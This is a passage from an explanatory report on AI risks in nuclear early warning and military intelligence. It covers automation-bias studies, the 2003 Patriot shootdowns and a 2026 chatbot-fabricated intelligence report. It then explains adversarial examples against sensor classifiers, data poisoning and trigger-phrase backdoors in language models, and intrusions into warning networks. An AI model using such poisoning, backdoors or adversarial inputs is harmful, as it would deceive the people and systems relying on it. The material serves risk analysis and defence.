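Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested trust in AI with a task loosely modelled on military identification. They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants identified aircraft and could change their first answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.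 They examined who switched answers, and how this related to people's knowledge and experience of AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

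The finding suggests that a short course on AI could leave officers more trusting than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain their behaviour. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Warning crews train together for years and know that a mistake could kill millions, which could make them either more careful or more willing to defer to the machine.

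*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no errors.

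The training clearly did not protect them fully, but the comparison overstates the harm from bad advice. The second group had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap comes from the first group having less good advice. Adding a third group with no AI would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept a machine's bad advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Participants relied more on the model's answers, including wrong ones, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People therefore seem to treat a fluent explanation partly as a sign that the answer is good, even when it is wrong.

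*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. For example, people could quickly follow a highlighted path and see whether it ran through a wall. By this reasoning, a display that shows "radar alone 5%" should help a warning crew more than a paragraph of argument, because the crew can call the radar site to check.

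Human review can also make a decision worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A crew might therefore add errors when it reviews a classifier that already sorts ordinary tracks better than people do, though no such comparison of people and AI exists for a mass nuclear attack.

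### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the F-16, but killed no one.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its rule for recognising such missiles was too broad. The Patriot crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The supposed missile was heading for their battery, and they had about a minute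 to decide whether to fire.

The crew had full authority to hold fire but lacked independent information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry also criticised their training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification.

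A second battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them. The battery was in automatic mode, so although people took part at every stage, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone having decided to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in its official review, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), that the Patriot had succeeded in its main task by defeating all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. By that count, two of the eleven targets that Patriots hit were friendly.

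The Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries had too little contact with other units. It also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With that many flights, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each friendly aircraft could lead to a shootdown. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

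Patriot's software used rules written by engineers, so automation bias can occur without machine learning. The shootdowns cannot show how common the bias was, because when a crew rejected a wrong classification, there was no shootdown to investigate.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship, spring 2026

Unlike the Patriot errors, which began with radar tracks, a false report in the spring of 2026 began with a chatbot. It led American forces to go after a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The false report was intelligence about the ship's supposedly nuclear cargo, not a missile warning, and early-warning sensors and nuclear forces had no reported part in the episode.

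Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

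The military prepared to intercept the ship. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation, and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. Ynet doesn't say why officials looked again, so it could have been a routine step or one person's suspicion. The difference matters because a routine step would probably catch the next such error too.

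The account relies on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

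Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

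Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" but cites a public report as its basis, so it does not confirm the story. The senators complained that the Pentagon had put faster adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance" and asked whether there had been other significant failures that the public did not know about.

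If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had the authority and enough time to stop, but they had no sign that the central claim came from a chatbot. Reformatting the findings made this worse, because they then looked like documents that officers are used to trusting. Shanahan had warned about this kind of unlabelled AI output a year earlier.

Requiring human approval would not have prevented the error either, since people were already approving each step. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction is much weaker, because it depends on China answering the boarding with force and both governments then letting the fighting grow into a nuclear war. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding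 would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and, in the wrong circumstances, could have led to a wider conflict.

### Will people keep catching the errors?

The case for optimism is that people have caught the errors so far. Officers stopped or waited out all eight serious false alarms described earlier, from 1960 to 1995, and officials stopped the boarding in 2026. In each case, people could draw on something outside the faulty system, even if only a general sense of what an attack should look like.

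Eight cases are too few to support much confidence that people will catch such errors. Two came from the same faulty chip, and all of them happened when crews relied less on software than they do now, so they are not a fair sample of independent events. Even if they were, eight successes out of eight would show with 95 per cent confidence only that people catch more than about 69 per cent of them.

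People did not catch the errors behind the Patriot shootdowns, or the one that led to an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes two main failures in the Minab strike. An intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school was missed, and systems did not share data. The senators' letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data.

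According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that errors like the one involving the Chinese ship had happened before and that the armed services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Published cases are a poor guide to how often human review works, because errors that people catch early attract little attention and errors that nobody catches may never become known.

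People may also get worse at catching errors as they use AI more. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After they began using the AI for some examinations, their detection rate in examinations without it was 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

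Missile-warning crews could lose skill in a similar way. If Northrop Grumman's filter works as well in service as it did in its trial, operators will get only a fifth of their present practice in recognising false tracks. The remaining tracks would probably be the difficult ones, and operators could use the time saved to study them more closely. But if the filter failed during a crisis, they would face five times as many tracks as they were used to, including easy ones they had not judged for years.

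## How an adversary could deceive sensors and classifiers

The false alarms from 1960 to 1995 seem to have been accidents, but an adversary could also try to deceive a warning system. SIPRI warns that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks on their integrity, which could cause critical errors in threat assessment.

### Who would gain

A state planning to destroy another's missile silos would want to hide its attack for as long as possible. In Blair's timetable the president has at most seven minutes to decide, so a delay of that length in the first warning would prevent the target from launching its silo-based missiles in time. The target's submarines could still retaliate, so the deception would be worth little unless the attacker thought it could deal with them too.

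The benefit of faking an attack is less clear. If Russia made American sensors report Russian missiles, the United States might respond by launching real ones at Russia. A rival might hope to provoke a smaller reaction, such as bombers starting their engines, to learn how American forces respond, but it could not control how far the reaction went.

A third party would have a stronger motive, because the retaliation would fall on someone else. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that an outsider sets off. The outsider would have to make the attack seem to come from the right country, which is difficult because infrared satellites locate launches. It would also have to accept the fallout, the economic collapse and the risk that the two rivals would discover who had tricked them. A group that did not care about these consequences would be the most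 willing to try, but it would probably also be the least capable of starting such a war.

An attacker could also cause so many false alarms that crews stopped believing any alarm. In the earlier worked example, an attacker who caused one false alarm a month would cut the chance that an alarm was real from 1 per cent to about 0.008 per cent. Crews would then have good reason to dismiss the next alarm, even if it was real. However, every false alarm would give the defenders a recording of the trick to study and would carry a small risk of provoking a real launch. Minor false tracks that waste a crew's time would be safer for the attacker than full alarms.

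Interfering with warning sensors is dangerous even if nobody believes the false signal. Tamburrini points out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on "warning and attack assessment capabilities" among the events that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. The review did not limit this to attacks with a particular kind of weapon.

### Decoys, jamming and spoofing

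A decoy is an object that resembles a weapon. There is almost no air in space to slow a light object, so a balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead, and a radar may struggle to tell them apart. Decoys are a serious problem for missile defence, which has to choose what to shoot at. They matter less for early warning, because crews can report an attack without knowing which objects carry warheads. Decoys might even make the attack look larger.

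Decoys are much less useful against infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust plume at launch. A convincing decoy would have to give off as much heat as a large rocket engine and move like one, so it would more or less have to be a large rocket. A state could launch real rockets to confuse its rival, but the rival would be right to report a launch and would only have to work out what it meant, as in March 1980.

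Jamming hides a signal by overwhelming the sensor. A jammer can transmit radio noise at a radar's frequency until it masks the echoes, and a laser can dazzle an infrared sensor. But crews usually notice jamming, and in a crisis they might take the outage itself as a sign of attack. An attacker who jammed the sensors before a surprise attack might therefore alert the defenders earlier than the missiles would have.

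Spoofing means feeding a sensor or system false signals that it takes for real ones. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return:

*distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2*

If a transmitter copies a radar's pulse and sends the copy back one millisecond late, the radar will place the object 150 kilometres too far away. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused the radar at Thule to measure distance incorrectly. To imitate a missile, a false echo would also have to come from the right direction and change in strength and frequency as a real one would. Radar designers can make this harder by varying the pulses.

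All these methods work on the sensor, so they can affect fixed-rule software as well as machine learning. With a learned classifier, an attacker can also shape a signal so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, even if the sensor measures it accurately.

### Why tiny changes can have a large effect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a classifier misclassifies it. Tamburrini describes several well-known cases. Researchers made small changes to pictures of school buses, and a neural network labelled them as ostriches. Others made a model turtle that a network classified as a rifle. A third group used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and the software classified it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

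The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most a small amount, ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight by ε and decreases every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score upwards, and the total is:

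*largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)*

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. Changing each input by ε = 0.02, or about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, can then move the score by 2.

A common formula for turning a score into a probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). A score of −1 gives 27 per cent and a score of +1 gives 73 per cent. The attacker could therefore turn "probably not a missile" into "probably a missile" without changing any pixel by more than 2 per cent of the brightness range. Changing each pixel in the opposite direction would hide a missile in the same way.

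Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect on the score. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and each pixel went up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by about 0.02, and the probability by less than half a percentage point. A classifier can therefore pass thousands of tests with noisy data and still be easy to fool on purpose.

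How much each input must change also depends on how many the attacker can alter. An attacker who could alter only 100 of the 10,000 pixels, all of average weight, would have to change each by the full range from 0 to 1 to move the score by 1. This is why attacks on real-world objects often use conspicuous patches.

A neural network behaves roughly like a linear classifier when the changes to its input are small enough. Anyone who has its weights can calculate which way to shift each input value to cause an error. An attacker without the weights can design the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, an effect researchers call transfer.

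### Altering the data

There are no public experiments on a missile-warning classifier. The closest evidence comes from experiments on software that interprets satellite photographs, thermal-camera pictures and radar images. Researchers attack this software either digitally, by editing the data directly, or physically, by changing an object or its surroundings and letting a real sensor record the result.

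The largest effects come from digital attacks by someone who knows the model. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six models that identify what has changed between two images of the same place. The attack altered each pixel by at most 2 parts in 255, less than half the ε in the worked example. The models' main scores fell from 62–76 out of 100 to 8–11.

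Altering only one of the two images still cut the score by 53 to 73 per cent. The software missed some real changes and reported others that had not happened, so an attacker could use this weakness either to hide changes or to fake them. An analyst using such software to monitor missile bases might miss a new silo or report one that did not exist.

Yu and colleagues found that attacks designed using one model were considerably weaker against another. The attacker would also need access to the image files, and anyone who had broken that far into a warning network might have simpler ways to do damage. But *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists robustness to such attacks as an open problem for satellite-image classifiers and includes military reconnaissance among the uses at risk.

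### Altering what the sensor sees

Physical attacks do not require access to the data, but they are harder to carry out. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera cannot simply be reused against an infrared camera, because infrared cameras record the heat an object gives off. *AdvDyn* (2026) adds that, outside the laboratory, a thermal pattern's sharp edges blur and its temperature drifts.

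In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made clothing with 36 hidden squares of insulating material, which look like cold patches to a thermal camera. They used a 3D computer model to choose where to put the squares, then photographed volunteers wearing the clothes. The table shows how often the detectors failed to find the wearer.

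| | Detector known to the attacker | Unknown detector, pattern designed on one model | Unknown detector, pattern designed on three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | 86% | 26–58% | 70–81% |
| Real clothing | 77–80% | About 19–50% | About 57–68% |

Squares in random positions hid the wearer from the known detector only 23 to 27 per cent of the time, so most of the effect came from the design and not from the insulation alone. By designing the pattern on three models at once, Zhu and colleagues recovered much of what they had lost by not knowing the target detector, which is the most worrying result for a defender who relies on secrecy. But the effect dropped quickly beyond eight metres from the camera, and they noted that above 30°C the squares became almost as warm as the body.

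These success rates also depend on the confidence threshold above which a detector reports a person. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.7. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, found that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 could reduce an attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Many earlier attacks had only slightly reduced the detector's confidence.

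Yong and colleagues designed a heat-blocking patch to lower a detector's confidence, and tested it on a person walking towards a thermal camera. Between 25 and 35 metres away, the patch hid the person 88 per cent of the time at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 60 per cent at 0.3 and only 11 per cent at 0.1. A warning system that alerted crews at low confidence scores would likewise be harder to hide a missile from, but easier to trick into reporting a missile that did not exist.

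The patch worked better at long range, while the clothing worked better close up. Because these two experiments on people gave opposite results, neither is a good guide to how a classifier would respond to a rocket thousands of kilometres away.

### Radar images

The radar experiments are less realistic. Most concern synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal reflectors placed on and around military vehicles to make a classifier misidentify them. When the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle, four reflectors succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when their positions and orientations were random. When the attacker knew the exact angle, one reflector succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

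A layout designed against one classifier fooled a second 77 per cent of the time, more often than it fooled the first, but other combinations did much worse. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar. Their simulation leaves out shadows and some of the echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can place each reflector precisely, and the layout stops being optimal if the vehicle moves.

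Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, also criticise earlier attacks on radar images for ignoring what an attacker could physically do. They designed a digital change that resembles the effect of electronic jamming, which could make it easier to reproduce with a transmitter. If that works, a jammer could weaken only the parts of the signal that the classifier depends on instead of blinding the radar, and crews would be less likely to notice.

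Some radar classifiers may be fragile because they have learned to rely more on the background of an image than on the target. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports this pattern in the models it examined and exploits it by warping the image. The evidence is a type of heat map whose reliability other researchers have questioned, but the concern is plausible. For example, a missile classifier trained on launches from a few well-known test sites could partly be recognising the sites.

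### How far defences go

In 2023 Tamburrini wrote that no patch was available against manipulated inputs, because the weakness is inherent in current deep-learning methods. Defences have improved since then, but they still have drawbacks and gaps.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples and train the classifier to label them correctly. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) supplemented this training with knowledge of which kinds of object usually appear warmer than others. With normal training, one detector scored 82 out of 100 on ordinary infrared images and 8 to 13 under five digital attacks. With their best defence, it scored 74 on ordinary images and 67 to 71 under attack. On another set of images, the defended detector scored 64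 without an attack and 47 to 59 under attack.

This is a large improvement, but it made the detector worse at ordinary detection. A warning crew would have to accept that loss every day in return for protection against an attack that might never come. Zhu and colleagues found much less benefit against their clothing, where the best of the nine defences they tried, adversarial training, reduced the digital attack's success only from 86 to 75 per cent. The smaller benefit may be partly because they limited adversarial examples to a tenth of the training images to protect ordinary accuracy.

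A defence that stops today's attacks can also fail against a new one. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give this as a reason to seek certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. In the linear example, the score was −1 and the absolute weights added up to 100, so no change of less than 0.01 in each input could bring the score up to zero. For a neural network, developers have to calculate a limit on how fast the score can change as the inputs change, and a loose limit gives a guarantee too small to be useful.

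Hu and colleagues designed a network for which this limit is tight and built versions with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they improved certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent over earlier models of this type. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly with a guarantee that small changes to the image will not change the label.

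That result was for changes with a total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of that size spread evenly over 10,000 inputs alters each one by only 0.01, half the ε in the worked example. Turning a single pixel from black to white would also reach that limit. The guarantee therefore offers almost no protection against a visible patch or a row of reflectors.

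Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. Its guarantees also weaken as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that the certified accuracy of a 2019 version on ImageNet fell from 43 to 10 per cent as the permitted change, measured here as the sum of the changes to all the input values, rose from 0.5 to 3. The paper's new method certifies more images and runs nearly ten times faster.

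Even a perfect robustness certificate would guarantee only that small changes to the input don't change the classifier's answer, which could already be wrong. A certified classifier that misclassified sunlight on clouds as a missile would repeat the error if the sunlight changed slightly.

### Could it work against a real warning system?

An attacker trying to hide missiles would have a much harder task than the researchers did. Nothing can cover a rocket's plume the way an insulating patch covers part of a person. The attacker would also have to find a design that worked on several satellites and radars, even though the details of these sensors and their software are mostly secret.

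A large attack would be harder still to hide. Suppose a trick has an 80 per cent chance of hiding any one missile. If the chances are independent, the trick would hide all of ten missiles about 11 per cent of the time, and would almost never hide all of a hundred. The chances might not be independent, because a flaw that makes a classifier miss one missile could make it miss every missile of the same type, but the attacker could not be sure of this in advance.

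Faking an attack could be easier than hiding one, since a single false track might be enough to raise an alarm. However, a crew might doubt that a first strike would consist of one missile, as Petrov doubted an apparent attack of five. If the crew also required dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation from two different types of sensor, the attacker would have to produce matching false infrared and radar signals within minutes of each other. Sensor fusion could make this easier if strong false evidence from one sensor raised the combined score enough to outweigh the other sensor's reading.

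The risk from adversarial examples also depends on the kind of software. It is greatest when a classifier has thousands of inputs and an attacker can change them all slightly, because the small changes add up. Northrop Grumman's filter scores tracks using features such as motion, speed and altitude, which probably gives an attacker far fewer inputs to adjust. A missile that has to reach its target also cannot change its speed and altitude freely. A classifier that worked directly on raw infrared images would have many more inputs, although a distant missile might occupy only a few pixels.

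The attacker also could not rehearse properly. The researchers could test a pattern, check the detector's score and try again. A state that fired a specially designed missile in view of American satellites would not learn its score, and the Americans would keep the recording. AI Frontiers expects that rival military AI systems will first interact directly in a live confrontation, because no country will reveal what its systems can do. A software update could also make a deception useless after years of preparation.

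Keeping a classifier secret does not entirely remove the danger. Zhu and colleagues fooled detectors that their attack was not designed for, and Yu and colleagues cite research in which attackers used public models as stand-ins for systems built on them. If a contractor adapted a public model for missile warning, an adversary could test attacks on the public model. An adversary who stole the classifier itself could test attacks on it in simulation, but would still have to turn the result into a physical signal.

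A human operator might catch a classifier's mistake. Tamburrini argues that an operator would not mistake a school bus for an ostrich, because the changes that fool the machine are hardly visible to people. Human review offers less protection with radar. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret and so depend on software, which means an attacker has less need to be subtle. If a filter has already discarded a track, the operator may never see it.

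AI Frontiers cites this lack of robustness as one reason governments will not let AI make nuclear decisions. It also reports that recent Chinese war games have included attempts to "break intelligence", in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other's perceives. Those exercises concern conventional war, but the United States uses some satellites to warn of both conventional and nuclear attacks. Even if humans made every launch decision, they could be relying on data from a sensor that an adversary had learned to deceive in a conventional conflict.

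## Corrupted data, intrusions and false information

An adversary who cannot fool a satellite during a launch might still corrupt a warning system beforehand, or mislead the people who interpret its warnings. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presents the views of 32 senior experts on such dangers. The study grew out of a concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if technology makes that person's information unreliable. Several experts feared that a president could make "good decisions based on bad information". The study reports a range of opinions rather than a consensus, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

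### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change what the model later does. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the model already has, poisoning creates a new one.

In a crude attack, someone with access to an archive of recorded missile tracks changes the label on every launch of one missile type from "missile" to "harmless". A classifier trained on the archive would learn to label that missile type as harmless. Developers could discover this fairly easily by testing the classifier on launches whose labels they had checked separately.

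A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is much harder to find. The attacker adds training examples that link an unusual feature, such as a certain flicker in a rocket's plume, to the wrong label. The classifier then works normally unless the flicker appears. If the flicker occurred naturally in one track in a million, a test on 100,000 tracks, roughly the size of Northrop Grumman's trial, would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it. But the attacker would also have to build missiles that reliably produced the flicker.

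Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

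Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to change the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

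Producing gibberish is much simpler than giving a plausible but wrong assessment of a missile attack, and the researchers do not know whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned data. They also did not test whether triggers planted in the initial training survive the later training that companies give models before release. In a separate experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as the model trained on clean text. The largest models in the study were small by 2026 standards, and none of the models classified infrared tracks. The study undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model, but it does not show that 250 corrupted recordings would defeat a missile-warning system.

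### Closed data and outside suppliers

Anyone can publish text on the web that a company may later use to train a model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to corrupt 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset, more than a thousand times the share that was enough to corrupt the largest models they tested. To alter an archive of military sensor recordings, an attacker would instead need an insider, a compromised contractor or a way into the network.

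A closed archive is also small enough to inspect. If 250 of 100,000 tracks were corrupt, a random check of 1,000 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. In a web dataset of 260 million documents, the same check would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of 250 poisoned documents. Inspectors would still have to recognise a corrupt track, and a wrong label on a faint infrared signal is much harder to spot than a page of gibberish.

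The simulated attacks in the training data are a weaker point. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues urged great care in developing and validating such data. An attacker who altered one setting in the simulator could corrupt every simulated attack it generated, and comparing the examples would not reveal the error.

Rivals also supply some of the real training data, since American satellites record Russian and Chinese test launches. A rival could give all its tests some feature that its missiles would lack in a war, and a classifier might come to rely on that feature to detect missiles. Keeping the training archive secret would not prevent this. The rival could not easily teach the classifier that the test launches were harmless, because American analysts would label them as missiles.

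Using outside suppliers reintroduces some of the risks that closed data avoid. A military organisation that adapts a commercial language model also takes on whatever the model learned from the public web, and its staff may never see the training data. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, which an adversary could infiltrate, although there is less research on how practical this would be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems in future improvements to NC3.

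Equipment can carry hidden faults too. Shaw and colleagues point to the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in 2024, after attackers put explosives in them through a commercial supply chain. A chip or software update for a warning system could pass every normal test and then fail on command. One of their experts described attacks that an adversary might prepare for years and then activate to weaken a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more.

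Shaw and colleagues suggest keeping a cryptographic record of the exact data used to train a model. This would expose any later change to the data but would not help if the data were already false when recorded. They also suggest having several distinct models vote on a warning, which would offer little protection if all of them were trained on the same corrupted simulator.

### Intrusions into warning networks

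An intruder in a warning network could interfere with the messages from sensors and classifiers without tampering with either. The failed chip of June 1980 had a similar effect, but it produced implausible numbers and displays that disagreed. An attacker could avoid both signs of error, but officers could still discover the deception by telephoning NORAD or checking the sensor data directly.

| Interference | What the intruder must reach | What changes | What would reveal it |
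|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a message | A computer that writes or relays warnings | Crews see false missiles or miss real ones | Sensor data that arrive by another route; a failed authentication code |
| Delaying a message | A relay, or software that queues messages | Crews and leaders have less time | Time stamps checked against an independent clock |
| Blocking a message | Every route the message could take | A command post receives no warning or order | Missing test messages; a call on another line |

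An authentication code is a short string that the sending computer calculates from the message and a secret key. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches. The code does not help if an intruder controls the sending computer, because that computer will attach a valid code to a false warning.

A delay could do harm even if no one saw false information. A two-minute delay in the first satellite report could use up almost a third of the seven minutes the president has in Blair's timetable, and most or all of the time Lewis allows.

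Blocking a launch order would be difficult because it can travel by several routes. Forging one would probably be harder, since missile crews check the codes before they act.

Launch crews may not be able to tell an intrusion from a fault. In October 2010, crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Blair later pointed out that the crews could not rule out at the time that a hacker had cut the links.

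### Why finding an intruder could be dangerous

Spying on a warning network and preparing to sabotage it both begin with gaining access to it. Defenders who find hidden software may not know for days what it is for. In a crisis, they might conclude that the other side is preparing to disable their warning systems before an attack.

How far they should believe this depends on what the intruder has done. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is preparing to strike. A rival planning to strike would have software inside the network 90 per cent of the time, and a rival with no such plan would have it there 45 per cent of the time, for spying. Finding the software should then raise the officials' estimate only to about 18 per cent. Suppose instead that they find the software shutting down warning links, which would happen 90 per cent of the time if the rival planned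 to strike and 1 per cent of the time if it did not. Their estimate should then rise to about 91 per cent. These invented figures show why treating every intrusion as preparation for war would be a serious mistake.

SIPRI warns that if a state used AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, the target might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have called an attack on nuclear command, control and communications assets highly escalatory.

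American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* suggests that leaders who doubt the integrity of their command systems might lash out in a crisis. Doubt could also restrain them, because a president who knows that someone has tampered with the warning network has good reason to distrust its alarms. The pressure to act would be greatest if leaders feared that the intruder would soon block their orders. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, has recommended discussing these uncertainties with Russia and China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

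### What public audits can show

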